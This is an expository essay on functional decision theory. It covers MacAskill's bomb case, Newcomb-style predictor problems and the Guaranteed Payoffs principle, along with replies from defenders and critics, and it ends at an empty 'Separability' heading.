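# The bomb case and the guaranteed-payoffs objection to functional decision theory

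## Predictors, boxes and the rival decision theories

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of how a rational agent should choose. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) as an alternative to the two established theories, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). The three theories agree about ordinary choices but disagree when someone has predicted what the agent will do and arranged her options accordingly. The philosopher William MacAskill used such a case to object to FDT in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). In his case, a nearly infallible predictor has made a mistake, and the agent must choose between a box that visibly contains a live bomb and a safe box that costs $100. Under FDT, she should take the box with the bomb. MacAskill holds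 that no plausible theory can recommend an option that the agent knows for certain to be worse. Defenders of FDT reply that an agent who would take that box almost never encounters the bomb.

All three theories start from expected utility, which is the average utility of an act's possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability if the agent performs the act. If dollars measure utility, a ticket that pays $100 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing is worth $30, so an agent who maximises expected utility buys it at $20 and declines it at $40. The theories differ in how they interpret "if the agent performs the act", specifically in what she should hold fixed and what she should let vary when she imagines each option.

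### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick introduced the standard test case to the philosophical literature in 1969. An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). A predictor whose past forecasts were right 99% of the time has put the million in box B if and only if it forecast that she would one-box. The predictor has already left, and the contents of the boxes will not change.

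According to EDT, one should choose the act that would be the best news, meaning the act conditional on which expected utility is highest. An agent who learns that she will take only box B should be 99% confident that it is full, which makes one-boxing worth $990,000. If she learns that she will take both boxes, she should give the million a probability of only 0.01, which makes two-boxing worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. An agent who follows EDT therefore takes only box B.

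Under CDT, an agent should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. The million is already in box B or it is not, and nothing the agent does now can change that. Let *p* be her probability that the box is full. One-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more for any value of *p*, so she takes both boxes. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, so a causal decision theorist usually finds box B empty and leaves with $1,000. The standard defence, which Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to the philosopher James Joyce, is that the problem rewards irrationality, so doing badly in it is no criticism of a rational agent.

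According to FDT, an agent should choose as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever something runs or accurately models it. The predictor has such a model, so when the agent imagines choosing differently, she also imagines a different forecast. One-boxing then has an expected value of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, as under EDT. One objection is that an agent who has decided to one-box is now almost sure that box B is full, and might as well take the other $1,000 too. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that to imagine taking both boxes, she has to imagine her decision procedure reaching the opposite conclusion, in which case the predictor would have foreseen it and box B would probably be empty. They do not suppose that any signal travels back in time.

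EDT and FDT both support one-boxing, but for different reasons, and they disagree about the smoking lesion problem. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but that a certain lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and escaping the cancer at $1,000,000. On the simplest version of EDT she should refrain, since smoking would be a sign that she has the lesion. On CDT she should smoke, because abstaining would not prevent the cancer. On FDT she should also smoke, because the lesion, though correlated with her choice, does not work by modelling her deliberation, so she has no reason to treat its presence as depending on her decision. Yudkowsky and Soares think the case is badly confused and would like philosophers to drop it, but it remains the quickest way to see the difference. MacAskill distinguishes the theories by which correlations between an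 act and events it does not cause are relevant: none on CDT, all on EDT, and on FDT only those that would change if the agent's algorithm had a different output.

### Subjunctive dependence

*Subjunctive dependence* is the relation that a forecast has to a choice and a lesion does not. It holds between two systems when both compute or model the same function, so that both their outputs would differ if the function's output did. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate it with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each working out 6288 + 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but anyone who reads 7336 on the first can be confident about the second, because both are doing the same sum. The calculators also both happen to be pink, but this is a coincidence, since one would still be pink if the other's owner had bought a green model instead.

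A simulation of a person fits the same pattern. If a predictor runs a program that reproduces an agent's deliberation step by step, the program and the agent are like two calculators doing the same sum. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, describe such systems as having identical results for logical rather than causal reasons. On FDT, an agent should therefore cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with an exact psychological twin in another room. Defecting would gain her $1,000 if the twin's choice stayed fixed, but the twin is following the same reasoning, so either both cooperate and get $1,000,000 each or both defect and get $1,000 each. The dependence is less reliable when a predictor has only a rough model of the agent. Such a predictor is like a calculator with an occasional fault, whose output is still good evidence about the sum but not conclusive.

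FDT asks what would follow if a deterministic function had a different output for a given input, which is impossible because it has only one. MIRI's announcement *New paper* (2017) compares this to asking how the world would look if a different number were the largest in the set {1, 2, 3}. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory account of such reasoning and call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. The philosopher Alexander Kocurek, who favours CDT, thinks the problem of impossible suppositions can be solved, as he writes in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. What subjunctive dependence amounts to is also disputed, and MacAskill denies that there is any fact of the matter about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. This dispute matters less for the bomb case than for most others, because MacAskill's predictor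 there runs a simulation of the agent, which is about as clear an instance of subjunctive dependence as a defender of FDT could want.

### The version with transparent boxes

In the original problem, the agent cannot see what the predictor has done. Yudkowsky and Soares use a variant from Gary Drescher in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent would take only box B after seeing that both boxes are full. In this case, the agent sees the million in box B before choosing.

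Under CDT, she now compares $1,001,000 for both boxes with $1,000,000 for one. She makes the same comparison under EDT, because once she can see the money, taking both boxes is no longer evidence that it is missing. She therefore takes both boxes under either theory. Under FDT, she takes only box B and leaves the $1,000 she can see in the other box.

Wolfgang Schwarz, a decision theorist who refereed the Yudkowsky and Soares paper for a journal, explains what is odd about this in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). The agent knows that the million is in the box because she can see it, but on FDT what she sees is irrelevant, because what matters is what the box would contain on different assumptions about what FDT recommends. He calls the recommendation insane. He also grants, about a blackmail case he treats in the same way, that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.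 Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they are tempted by the extra $1,000. They answer that in 99 cases out of 100 the kind of agent who would give in to that temptation is looking at an empty box. They also argue that the choice has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, in which many people think a rescued traveller should pay the driver who foresaw that he would.

### The FDT rule

The reason FDT gives this answer lies in one detail of its formal rule. An agent has a probability distribution *P*, a graph *G* showing what depends on what, and an observation *x*. *V* stands for the utility of the outcome and E for an expected value. The operator "do", which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets a variable to a chosen value and recalculates only what lies downstream of it in the graph. As Yudkowsky and Soares write them, the two rules are:

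CDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = argmaxₐ E( *V* | do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x* )

FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = argmaxₐ E( *V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*) )

Here argmaxₐ means "the act *a* for which the following quantity is greatest". The inner FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) in the second line is a variable in the agent's model of the world, representing her decision function's output on that input.

The calculators illustrate the first difference, which is that a causal decision theorist imagines altering her physical act, while a functional decision theorist imagines altering the output of the function behind it, along with everything that depends on that output. The second difference is that the CDT rule contains the term Obs = *x*, which excludes every course of events in which the agent would have observed something else. The FDT rule has no such term and uses the observation only as an input to the function. The observation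 determines which output the agent is choosing, her output for a full box or her output for an empty one, but does not change the probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares write that Fiona, their model FDT agent, "does not react to observations by conditioning her distribution".

The boxes are transparent, and Fiona sees that box B is full. Let *q* be the probability that she would take both boxes if she saw it empty.

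- Suppose her function outputs one-boxing for a full box. With probability 0.99 the predictor forecasts this correctly and Fiona gets $1,000,000. With probability 0.01 the predictor errs, box B is empty, and Fiona gets $1,000 × *q*. The total is $990,000 + $10*q*.
- Suppose it outputs two-boxing for a full box. With probability 0.01 the predictor errs and Fiona gets $1,001,000. With probability 0.99 box B is empty and she gets $1,000 × *q*. The total is $10,010 + $990*q*.

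One-boxing wins by at least $979,010, whatever the value of *q*. But look at what went into the totals. Both include courses of events in which box B is empty, and Fiona is looking at a full one. Had she first conditioned on what she saw, she would have struck those out and faced CDT's comparison of $1,001,000 with $1,000,000. (The formula that Yudkowsky and Soares print for this particular case does carry a term for the observation, and their second total contains a misprint, but the arithmetic they describe follows the general rule.)

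The same feature produces the verdict in the bomb case. An agent who follows FDT still includes in her calculation the far more probable scenario in which the box is harmless, even while she is looking at the bomb.

### Policies, priors and updateless decision theory

Two terms make the disagreement easier to state. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an act to each thing the agent might observe. A *prior* is the set of probabilities she assigns before making the observation in question. With transparent boxes there are two things she might see in box B and two acts open to her, and so four policies. These are their expected values by the prior, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time:

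| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Take B only | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take B only | Take B only | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take B only | $10,010 |

The policy in the top row is best for the agent *ex ante*, before she sees what is in the boxes. Once she has seen the million, keeping to that policy costs her $1,000, so it is worse *ex post*. The arithmetic is correct in both cases. The boxes and payoffs are the same, and the two judgements differ only in whether the probabilities take account of what she has seen.

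Updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative of FDT, judges choices only ex ante. It says an agent should pick the policy with the highest expected utility by her prior, without first updating on what she observes. The idea goes back to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which describes the agent as a program that receives a string of memories and sense data and must return a string in reply. The program works out what would follow from each possible reply to that input, in every world it cares about. The procedure has no separate step at which the agent revises her probabilities.

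In Dai's original theory, an agent chooses her response to each input separately, which proved to be a weakness. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, gives an example. Someone flips a coin, shows the agent the result, and offers her $10 or $20. She gets nothing unless she would have made the same choice had the coin landed the other way. An agent who considers heads alone may expect that she would take $10 on tails, in which case she should take $10 on heads too. An agent who compares whole policies, as in Dai's revised version, UDT 1.1, takes $20 either way.

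MIRI describes FDT as a generalisation of UDT, and as an umbrella that carries fewer philosophical commitments and is easier to explain. It also describes FDT as the successor to Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory, which in MIRI's view made the mistake of conditioning on observations. FDT and UDT differ in how they work out the consequences of a choice. The published version of FDT alters a graph, much as CDT does, while Dai preferred something nearer to the conditional probabilities of EDT. The two theories are close on policies, though. The rule printed above selects single acts, but Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version of FDT that selects policies. They say this change matters in certain dilemmas with several agents, but in none of the cases they discuss.

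## The bomb case and the argument that it refutes the theory

An agent who one-boxes with transparent boxes knowingly gives up $1,000 but still leaves with $1 million. The possible loss is much greater in the bomb case, which MacAskill describes in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent faces two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one. Left contains a live bomb that will certainly set her on fire and burn her slowly to death if she takes it. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100.

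A predictor who died long ago forecast the agent's choice by running a simulation of her and seeing which box it took. The predictor's rule was to put a bomb in Left if the forecast was Right, and to put nothing in Left if the forecast was Left. Such forecasts are wrong once in a trillion trillion times. The predictor also left a note explaining that the forecast was Right, so there is a bomb in Left. The agent is the only person left in the universe. She has a happy life, and she knows that she will never meet another agent or face another predicted choice.

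### What the stipulations rule out

Most of these details remove an ordinary reason for taking one box or the other. The boxes are open, so the agent can see what Left contains, whereas in Newcomb's original problem she would have to guess what is in one of the boxes. She cannot hope that the bomb is a dud or decline both boxes. Her life is happy, so death would be a loss to her.

Her isolation also matters, because people often have good reason to carry out a resolution that leaves them worse off at the time, and CDT can account for most such reasons. Someone who refuses to pay a kidnapper may deter the next one, and someone who keeps an inconvenient promise will find it easier to get help later. The last person in the universe has no reputation to protect and nobody to deter. The predictor is dead and cannot reward her, and nobody will predict her choices again, so she gains nothing in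 future from being the sort of person who takes Left.

Other details of the case favour FDT. Because the predictor runs a simulation, the case does not depend on MacAskill's separate argument that FDT goes wrong with cruder predictors, such as one who relies on a tendency of Scots to one-box and the English to two-box. Because of the $100 charge, the agent would gain something from an empty Left box, and the predictor's error rate is so small that, before she looks, she could count on that gain at almost no risk.

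The error rate must also be above zero. If the predictor were infallible, an agent who would take Left on seeing a bomb could never see one, and the question would be what to do in a situation that her own choice makes impossible. Abram Demski, who defends updateless theories, argues in his comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that the case therefore needs either a small chance of error or an account of how to reason about logically impossible decisions.

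### The verdicts of the three theories

With utility again in dollars, an empty Left box is worth $0 and Right is worth −$100. Yudkowsky and Soares value death in the desert at −$1,000,000 in their version of Parfit's hitchhiker. That figure can serve as a starting value for the agent's death here, although most people would pay more to avoid burning.

Under CDT, the agent first conditions on what she observes, which is a bomb in Left, and then compares the effects of her two possible acts:

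E( *V* | do(Act = Left), Obs = bomb ) = −$1,000,000

E( *V* | do(Act = Right), Obs = bomb ) = −$100

She takes Right.

Under EDT, she makes the same comparison for a different reason. Before she looked, learning that she would take Left would have been excellent news, because Left would then almost certainly be empty. Now that she has seen the bomb, the probability that it is in Left is 1 whichever box she takes, so taking Left is no longer evidence that the box is empty. Taking Right is now better news, even though it costs $100, so she takes Right.

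Under FDT, the agent chooses what her decision function outputs when she sees a bomb in Left, using the probabilities she had before she looked. Suppose the simulated agent also saw a bomb in Left, so the forecast and the real agent's act both depend on this output. Suppose also that she would take Left if she found it empty, since it would then be free.

- If her function outputs Left for a bomb, then with probability 1 − 10⁻²⁴ the predictor forecasts this correctly and leaves Left empty, and she takes it for nothing. With probability 10⁻²⁴ the predictor errs and she burns to death. The expected cost is 10⁻²⁴ × $1,000,000, or a billionth of a billionth of a dollar.
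- If her function outputs Right for a bomb, then with probability 1 − 10⁻²⁴ the predictor forecasts this correctly and puts a bomb in Left, and she pays $100. With probability 10⁻²⁴ the predictor errs, Left is empty, and she takes it for nothing. The expected cost is $100, less a negligible amount.

So on FDT she should take Left, even though she can see the bomb. Left has the lower expected cost as long as she values her life at less than about $10²⁶, which is $100 divided by the predictor's error rate.

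MacAskill attributes to the theory a kind of verdict that its defenders accept. Yudkowsky and Soares had already accepted one in 2017. In one of their cases, a blackmailer wrongly predicts that Fiona will pay $1,000 and threatens her with a loss of $1,000,000 unless she does. They write that Fiona refuses "even though she knows that the blackmailer predicted wrongly". *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, a 2021 reply to MacAskill, likewise concedes that FDT's answer in the bomb case "can only be left-boxing".

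### What the simulated agent saw

The calculation for FDT assumed that the simulated agent saw a bomb. MacAskill writes only that the predictor ran a simulation and saw what it did. Stuart Armstrong, in a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, called the case "a bit underdefined" for this reason. FDT's answer depends on what the simulated agent saw.

Suppose instead that the simulated agent saw an empty Left box. The forecast then depends on what the agent would do if she saw no bomb, so her output for a bomb does not affect it. Let *b* be the probability that Left contains a bomb. The expected cost is *b* × $1,000,000 if her function outputs Left for a bomb and *b* × $100 if it outputs Right. Right is better for any *b* above zero. The result is the same if the simulated agent chose between closed boxes, because that forecast does not depend on her response to a bomb either.

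| What the simulated agent saw | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bomb in Left | Right | Right | Left |
| No bomb in Left | Right | Right | Right |

The two versions also differ over whether the predictor has made a mistake. If the simulated agent saw an empty box, the predictor ought to have forecast Left, because anyone would take a free box over one that costs $100. The bomb's presence therefore means that the predictor has already erred, whatever the agent does now. If the simulated agent saw a bomb, an agent who takes Right confirms the forecast, and the trillion-trillion-to-one error has occurred only if the agent takes Left.

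The dispute is about the version in which the predictor forecast the agent's response to the bomb. MacAskill must have meant this version, since he explains the FDT verdict by saying that an algorithm that outputs Left now would also have output Left in the simulation. That follows only if the simulated agent was also responding to the bomb. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) makes this explicit in a rewritten case, "Bomb*", where the predictor forecasts what the agent would do "when faced with exactly this situation" of seeing a bomb in Left. Bomb* has no note and no simulation, and Right holds a glitter bomb that would take hours to clean up. *Reframing* still concludes that FDT recommends Left, so the objection does not depend on the gap in MacAskill's wording.

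### The objection in premises

MacAskill does not number his premises, but his argument comes to this:

1. The agent is certain that Left holds a bomb that will kill her if she takes it, and that Right will cost her $100.
2. Burning to death is worse for her than losing $100.
3. An agent who is certain of the state of the world and of each act's payoff should choose the act with the highest payoff. (This is the principle that MacAskill calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*.)
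4. So she should take Right. (From 1, 2 and 3.)
5. According to FDT, she should take Left.
6. The bomb case is coherent, and a theory of rational choice that gives the wrong answer in a coherent case is false, however improbable the case.
7. So FDT is false. (From 4, 5 and 6.)

Nobody disputes that burning to death is worse than losing $100. Each of the other premises has its opponents.

Some defenders deny that the agent is certain of her situation (premise 1). According to *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025), she should take Left, but MacAskill is wrong to say that she does so in full knowledge that she will burn, because the simulated agent sees just what she sees and she cannot tell which of the two she is. Others think that anyone who seemed to be in such a situation should sooner doubt what she had heard about the predictor. MacAskill anticipates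 the more general objection that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of an empirical fact, and answers that a similar principle would hold for near-certainty.

Most defenders of FDT and UDT object to Guaranteed Payoffs (premise 3). They hold that an agent should judge her options by her prior even when she has no uncertainty left, and they point out that Parfit's hitchhiker also breaks the principle when he pays a driver who has already rescued him.

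A third group denies that FDT recommends Left (premise 5). Some assume that the simulated agent saw no bomb. Others argue that the note changes the problem, because an agent who might read a note has more policies to compare than one who could not. Under many assumptions about when notes appear, they argue, the best of these policies has the agent take Right.

The last kind of reply is that the case does not count against the theory even if the theory's verdict looks bad (premise 6). Demski writes that an FDT agent in effect rejects problems that are improbable by their own description, and gives the bomb only a trillion-trillionth of the weight when choosing a strategy. Other defenders call the case unfair.

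One response, suggested in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, is to accept the whole argument and treat FDT as a theory of what an agent should have committed herself to in advance. On this view, taking Left is irrational, but a person who had committed herself thoroughly enough would do it anyway. The author does not think this is the best way to see the matter, but offers it as a framing that critics may find easier to accept.

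### The critics' case

MacAskill thinks that a great deal of further work might answer his objections about what counts as running the same algorithm. He does not think FDT can be repaired to meet the bomb objection, because FDT "in any form will violate Guaranteed Payoffs". In the bomb case, he accepts the simulation, the subjunctive dependence and FDT's calculation of the agent's prospects. With a more precise account of any of these, FDT would still recommend taking the box with the bomb.

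He also thinks that FDT's verdict here is much less plausible than the worst verdicts of CDT and EDT. This comparison has some merit. Under FDT, the agent dies to save $100. An agent who two-boxes under CDT could not have done better, given what the predictor had put in the boxes, and one who refrains from smoking under EDT gives up only a modest pleasure.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case in which CDT appears to do about as badly. Death, a perfect predictor, will be waiting tomorrow in whichever of two cities the agent chooses. For $1 she can buy a truly random coin, which would make her choice unpredictable and give her an even chance of survival. Under CDT she treats Death's location as independent of her choice, so she acts as if she already had at least an even chance and declines the coin. She goes to certain death to save a dollar, which Yudkowsky and Soares call "wildly irrational".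 A critic can answer that this agent can miscalculate because she does not know where Death will be, while the agent facing the bomb has nothing left to calculate. Still, MacAskill's ranking of the theories' worst verdicts is less secure than his main argument, which does not depend on it.

The example may also persuade people partly because it is horrifying. One commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* imagines a button that pays $100 and carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death. The commenter thinks most people would refuse to press it, even though they accept far greater risks every day, and concludes that the bomb draws on a bias unrelated to FDT. The commenter suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. This is a fair test, but the objection still holds. FDT still tells the agent to take Left, even though she knows she will lose $1,000 when she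 could have lost only $100. Guaranteed Payoffs still forbids that choice, although the error is smaller and less shocking.

EDT recommends Right here, as CDT does, even though it supports one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and cooperation with a psychological twin. Someone can think that causal decision theorists are wrong about all the standard cases and still choose Right. So some defenders of FDT are wrong to suggest that the objection simply restates CDT.

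The usual first reply is that the case is rare. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* stresses that an agent who would take Left finds it empty in all but one of a trillion trillion cases, and so keeps both her life and her $100. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog answers in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026): "The fact that this case is rare doesn't matter!" A low probability is a reason to give an outcome little weight while one doesn't know whether it will happen, but this agent knows that the bomb is in Left. For her its probability is 1, and how unlikely it once was doesn't affect what will happen if she takes the box. Schwarz made much the same complaint about blackmail in 2018, writing that for someone who is already being blackmailed, not being blackmailed "isn't on the table".

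Defenders have told Bentham's Bulldog that it is unfair to describe the agent as burning "for no benefit", since she benefits from being disposed to take Left. Bentham's Bulldog replies that the description is accurate when she acts, because by then she knows that taking Left will bring her nothing good. The bomb case allows a stronger reply. The disposition was supposed to keep the bomb out of the box, and for this agent it failed, so she burns without ever having saved the $100 that was the point of her policy.

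Bentham's Bulldog adds a case in which the harmful act is not rare. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor simulates the agent to predict whether, thirty years after waking, she would painfully cut off her own leg for no benefit. The predictor is right 99.9% of the time and wakes her only if it predicts that she would. Let *W* be the value to her of waking and *L* the harm to her of losing the leg. An agent who would cut off her leg can expect 0.999 × (*W* − *L*), and an agent who would not can expect 0.001 × *W*. If waking is worth appreciably more to her than the leg, FDT implies that she should cut it off, even though she has already been awake for thirty years and keeping the leg could not undo that.

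Here a defender cannot reply that the agent will almost certainly never have to act on the policy, because an agent who follows FDT will almost certainly wake and then lose the leg. But she has her thirty years because of that policy, much as the hitchhiker is alive because he is someone who would pay the driver. A defender who thinks the hitchhiker should pay can also say that she should give up the leg. The same defence doesn't work for the agent facing the bomb, because her policy has brought her nothing.

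## The rule against choosing a certainly worse outcome

MacAskill's objection to FDT depends on Guaranteed Payoffs, which he treats in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* as a constraint on any plausible decision theory. Under this rule, if an agent currently assigns probability 1 to a state and knows the utility of every available act in that state, she should choose the act with the greatest utility there.

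MacAskill thinks the rule needs no support from expected utility theory. Agents use that theory to weigh possible outcomes by their probabilities, but an agent who knows the state already knows the outcome of each act. The expected utility of each act is then just the utility of its outcome. Rival theories of risk give the same result, including those that rank acts by their worst outcomes and those that give bad outcomes extra weight.

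The idea is also much older than the dispute over FDT. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, the philosophers Jack Spencer and Ian Wells say the main task of decision theory is easy when an agent knows what each option would yield, because she may choose an option if and only if it yields the most. They cite Frank Ramsey, who in 1926 began his account of choice with a person who has no doubts about anything and so does what he thinks will lead to the most good.

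### Dominance and certainty

Guaranteed Payoffs resembles dominance reasoning, in which an agent rejects an option because another is better in every state. The simplest form of that reasoning fails. Spencer and Wells describe a moviegoer who has just parked her car. An extortionist whose word she trusts will keep her windscreen safe for $10 and will smash it if she refuses. Replacing it would cost $1,000. Whether the windscreen ends up whole or broken, she is $10 better off not having paid. Yet she should obviously pay, because paying keeps it whole.

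Causal decision theorists therefore apply dominance only to states that the agent knows she cannot influence. Spencer and Wells call this version Causal Dominance, and it is the crucial premise of the standard argument for two-boxing.

Guaranteed Payoffs is weaker than Causal Dominance because it applies only when the agent knows which state she is in. In Newcomb's original problem she doesn't know, so the rule does not forbid one-boxing. An agent who follows EDT can reject Causal Dominance there and still obey Guaranteed Payoffs everywhere. On EDT, the value of an act is the sum over states of *P*(*s* | *a*) × *u*(*a*, *s*). If *P*(*s*) = 1, then *P*(*s* | *a*) = 1 for every act with nonzero probability, and the sum reduces to *u*(*a*, *s*). So she takes both boxes once she can see into them, and she takes Right in the bomb case. FDT still uses her earlier probabilities, so its sum does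 not reduce in the same way.

The weaker rule also survives a case that Spencer and Wells, themselves two-boxers, think refutes Causal Dominance. An agent may press a white or a black button with either hand, and she receives whatever is in the box of that colour. One box holds $100 and the other is empty. A predictor has tried to put the money in the box she will not choose. Its predictions are right 90% of the time when she uses her right hand, but only 50% when she uses her left. She gets a $5 bonus for using her right hand.

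Wherever the $100 is, pressing a given button with the right hand pays $5 more than pressing it with the left. But the agent gets the $100 only one time in ten when she uses her right hand, so her expected payoff is $15, compared with $50 when she uses her left. Spencer and Wells conclude that she should use her left hand. If the boxes were transparent, she would see where the $100 was, press that button with her right hand and collect $105. Guaranteed Payoffs requires her to do that, but it doesn't apply when the boxes are opaque.

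### Spencer's Guaranteed Principle

Spencer, in *An argument against causal decision theory*, defends a principle with nearly the same name. His *Guaranteed Principle* ranks decisions that an agent might face, whereas MacAskill's rule ranks the acts open to her within one decision. A decision guarantees $*n* if there is a particular option that she knows would yield $*n*, and it forces $*n* if she knows that every option would. According to Spencer, a rational agent always strictly prefers a decision that guarantees $*n* to one that forces a smaller sum, because a rational agent never prefers to have fewer options. The principle covers only perfectly rational agents; someone who expects to choose badly might sensibly prefer fewer options to avoid temptation.

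CDT satisfies MacAskill's rule but violates Spencer's. In Spencer's example, an agent gets $35 if she enters one room. In the other room she may take an envelope containing $40, or box A, or box B. The two boxes hold $100 in total. If a reliable predictor forecast that she would take one of the boxes, all the money is in the other, and if it forecast the envelope, each box holds $50. Whatever she believes about the forecast, her causal expected values for A and B add up to $100, so at least one of them is $50 or more. CDT therefore tells her to take a box instead of the envelope, and the box she takes is almost always empty. She can foresee this, so she enters the room with $35 even though she could be certain of $40 in the other room by taking the envelope.

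An agent who follows FDT would enter the second room and take the envelope, but she can still break MacAskill's rule. Suppose the agent who sees the bomb can also pay $150 to leave, and the predictor leaves the Left box empty only for someone who would stay and take Left. Under FDT she stays, takes Left and burns. Spencer's principle also requires her to stay, because she could then take Right and lose only $100.

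### Certainty about an empirical fact

MacAskill has two answers to the objection that nobody should be certain of an empirical fact. First, any proposition in the agent's evidence has probability 1 for her, and the presence of the bomb may be part of her evidence, depending on what counts as evidence. Second, one could construct a similar rule for near-certainty.

MacAskill does not write out such a rule, but one version is as follows. Let *D* be the difference between the best and worst payoffs possible in the problem, and let ε be a small probability. Suppose that the probability of state *s* is at least 1 − ε whichever act the agent performs. If act *a* pays more than act *b* in state *s* by more than 2ε*D*, the agent should not choose *b*. The chance that *s* does not hold can lower the expected payoff of *a* by at most ε*D* and raise that of *b* by at most ε*D*, so *a* still has the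 higher expected payoff. Unlike the original rule, this version depends on expected utility.

The condition "whichever act the agent performs" is needed because of another case in Spencer and Wells. Four boxes stand in a row. The middle two visibly hold $9 each. The outer two are closed, and one holds $10 while the other is empty. A reliable predictor put the $10 in the outer-right box if it predicted that the agent would take either left-hand box, and in the outer-left box if it predicted that she would take either right-hand box. An agent who expects to take the middle-left box is almost sure that the $10 is in the outer-right box. But if she takes the outer-right box, the predictor probably foresaw it and put the $10 in the outer-left box. Spencer and Wells think she should take one of the $9 boxes, but a near-certain rule without the condition would forbid this.

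The same condition is hard to meet with MacAskill's own numbers. Suppose the agent would mistakenly see a bomb in an empty box once in a billion times. If she takes Left after seeing a bomb, either the predictor has erred, which has a probability of 10⁻²⁴, or she has misperceived an empty box, which has a probability of 10⁻⁹. The second explanation is about 10¹⁵ times as likely. Given that she takes Left, the box is therefore almost certainly empty, and the near-certain rule does not apply. EDT would also recommend Left.

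MacAskill could avoid this by making the predictor less accurate. If it errs once in 100,000 times and the agent's death is still valued at −$1,000,000, FDT still recommends Left, which now has an expected cost of $10, against about $100 for Right. But if she takes Left after seeing a bomb, the predictor is now 10,000 times as likely to have erred as her eyes are, and the bomb is real with a probability of about 0.9999. With ε = 0.0001 and *D* = $1,000,000, the required margin is $200. Burning is $999,900 worse than paying, so the near-certain rule forbids Left, and FDT violates the rule. The objection therefore does not need perfect certainty, but without it the predictor must be much more fallible than the agent's eyesight.

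### Certainty about one's own act

Demski raises a different worry about certainty in his comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent who was certain of everything would be certain which act she would perform and what she would receive, so she would have nothing left to decide. EDT would also face a technical problem, because the act she is certain not to perform has probability 0, and probabilities conditional on it are normally undefined.

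Decision theorists usually deal with this by leaving the agent's act out of the state's description. Spencer and Wells, for example, require every state to be compatible with every option. In the bomb case, the state can be that the predictor forecast Right and put a bomb in Left. Since the predictor is very slightly fallible, that state is compatible with taking either box.

Demski sets the point aside, and adds that a version of FDT would agree with the rule "in terms of prior uncertainty". If only one state was ever possible, whatever the agent's decision procedure might output, both the rule and FDT recommend the act with the best outcome in that state. They disagree about agents who were once uncertain and no longer are.

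### Whether the rule begs the question

In the formal statement of the rule, *P* stands for the agent's present probabilities. Demski objects that this favours one side, because the dispute is partly about what it means to maximise utility. Someone who judges acts by prior probabilities could reply that CDT and EDT are the theories that fail in the bomb case, since they do not maximise expected utility as the agent would have calculated it before she looked.

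Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar charge against FDT. FDT's defenders often claim that it gets agents the most utility. But causal decision theorists can claim that their theory gets the most utility causally, and evidential decision theorists can claim that theirs gets the most evidentially. Each theory does best by its own standard, so no side can use its standard to refute the others.

Demski is right that Guaranteed Payoffs is not neutral, but it is not circular either. The payoff of an act can mean what will happen to this agent if she performs it. Most defenders of FDT accept that she will burn if she takes Left and lose $100 if she takes Right, so they agree about the payoffs in this sense, but they deny that these payoffs settle what she should do. MacAskill's rule is therefore a substantive claim that they reject, and to persuade them he needs a reason for it other than that it is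 obvious.

### Support from the objective "ought"

Spencer and Wells give one possible reason. They distinguish what an agent objectively ought to do, which depends on the actual facts, from what she rationally ought to do, which depends on the information she has. Suppose she can take one of three boxes. The middle box contains $9, one of the outer boxes contains $10, and the other is empty. If the $10 is on the right, she objectively ought to take the right-hand box. But she doesn't know where the $10 is, so she rationally ought to take the $9.

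They argue that the objective "ought" and the rational "ought" cannot conflict when the agent can follow the objective one. She can follow it if she is in a position to know which option would yield the most, and would still be in that position supposing she chose it. The agent facing the bomb meets this condition, because she knows that Right is better for her, and supposing that she takes Right gives her no reason to doubt it. So she rationally ought to take Right.

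Spencer and Wells use this principle to argue for two-boxing, so a one-boxer may suspect that it assumes CDT. They discuss an alternative suggested by Arif Ahmed, a committed one-boxer, on which the objectively best option is the one with the highest evidential expected value, given knowledge of every fact about which the agent's choice provides no evidence. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice is evidence about what is in box B, so this standard favours one-boxing. In the bomb case, she is already certain of the bomb and her choice provides no evidence about it, so Ahmed's standard favours Right, as the causal one does.

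A defender of FDT would have to propose a third standard, on which the objectively best act depends on the agent's prior. Such a standard is hard to believe. A well-informed friend who could see the bomb would tell the agent to take Right, and would not need to consider what might have happened instead. The defender could more naturally reply that rational choice need not follow the objective "ought", even when the agent knows what it requires.

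### Separability

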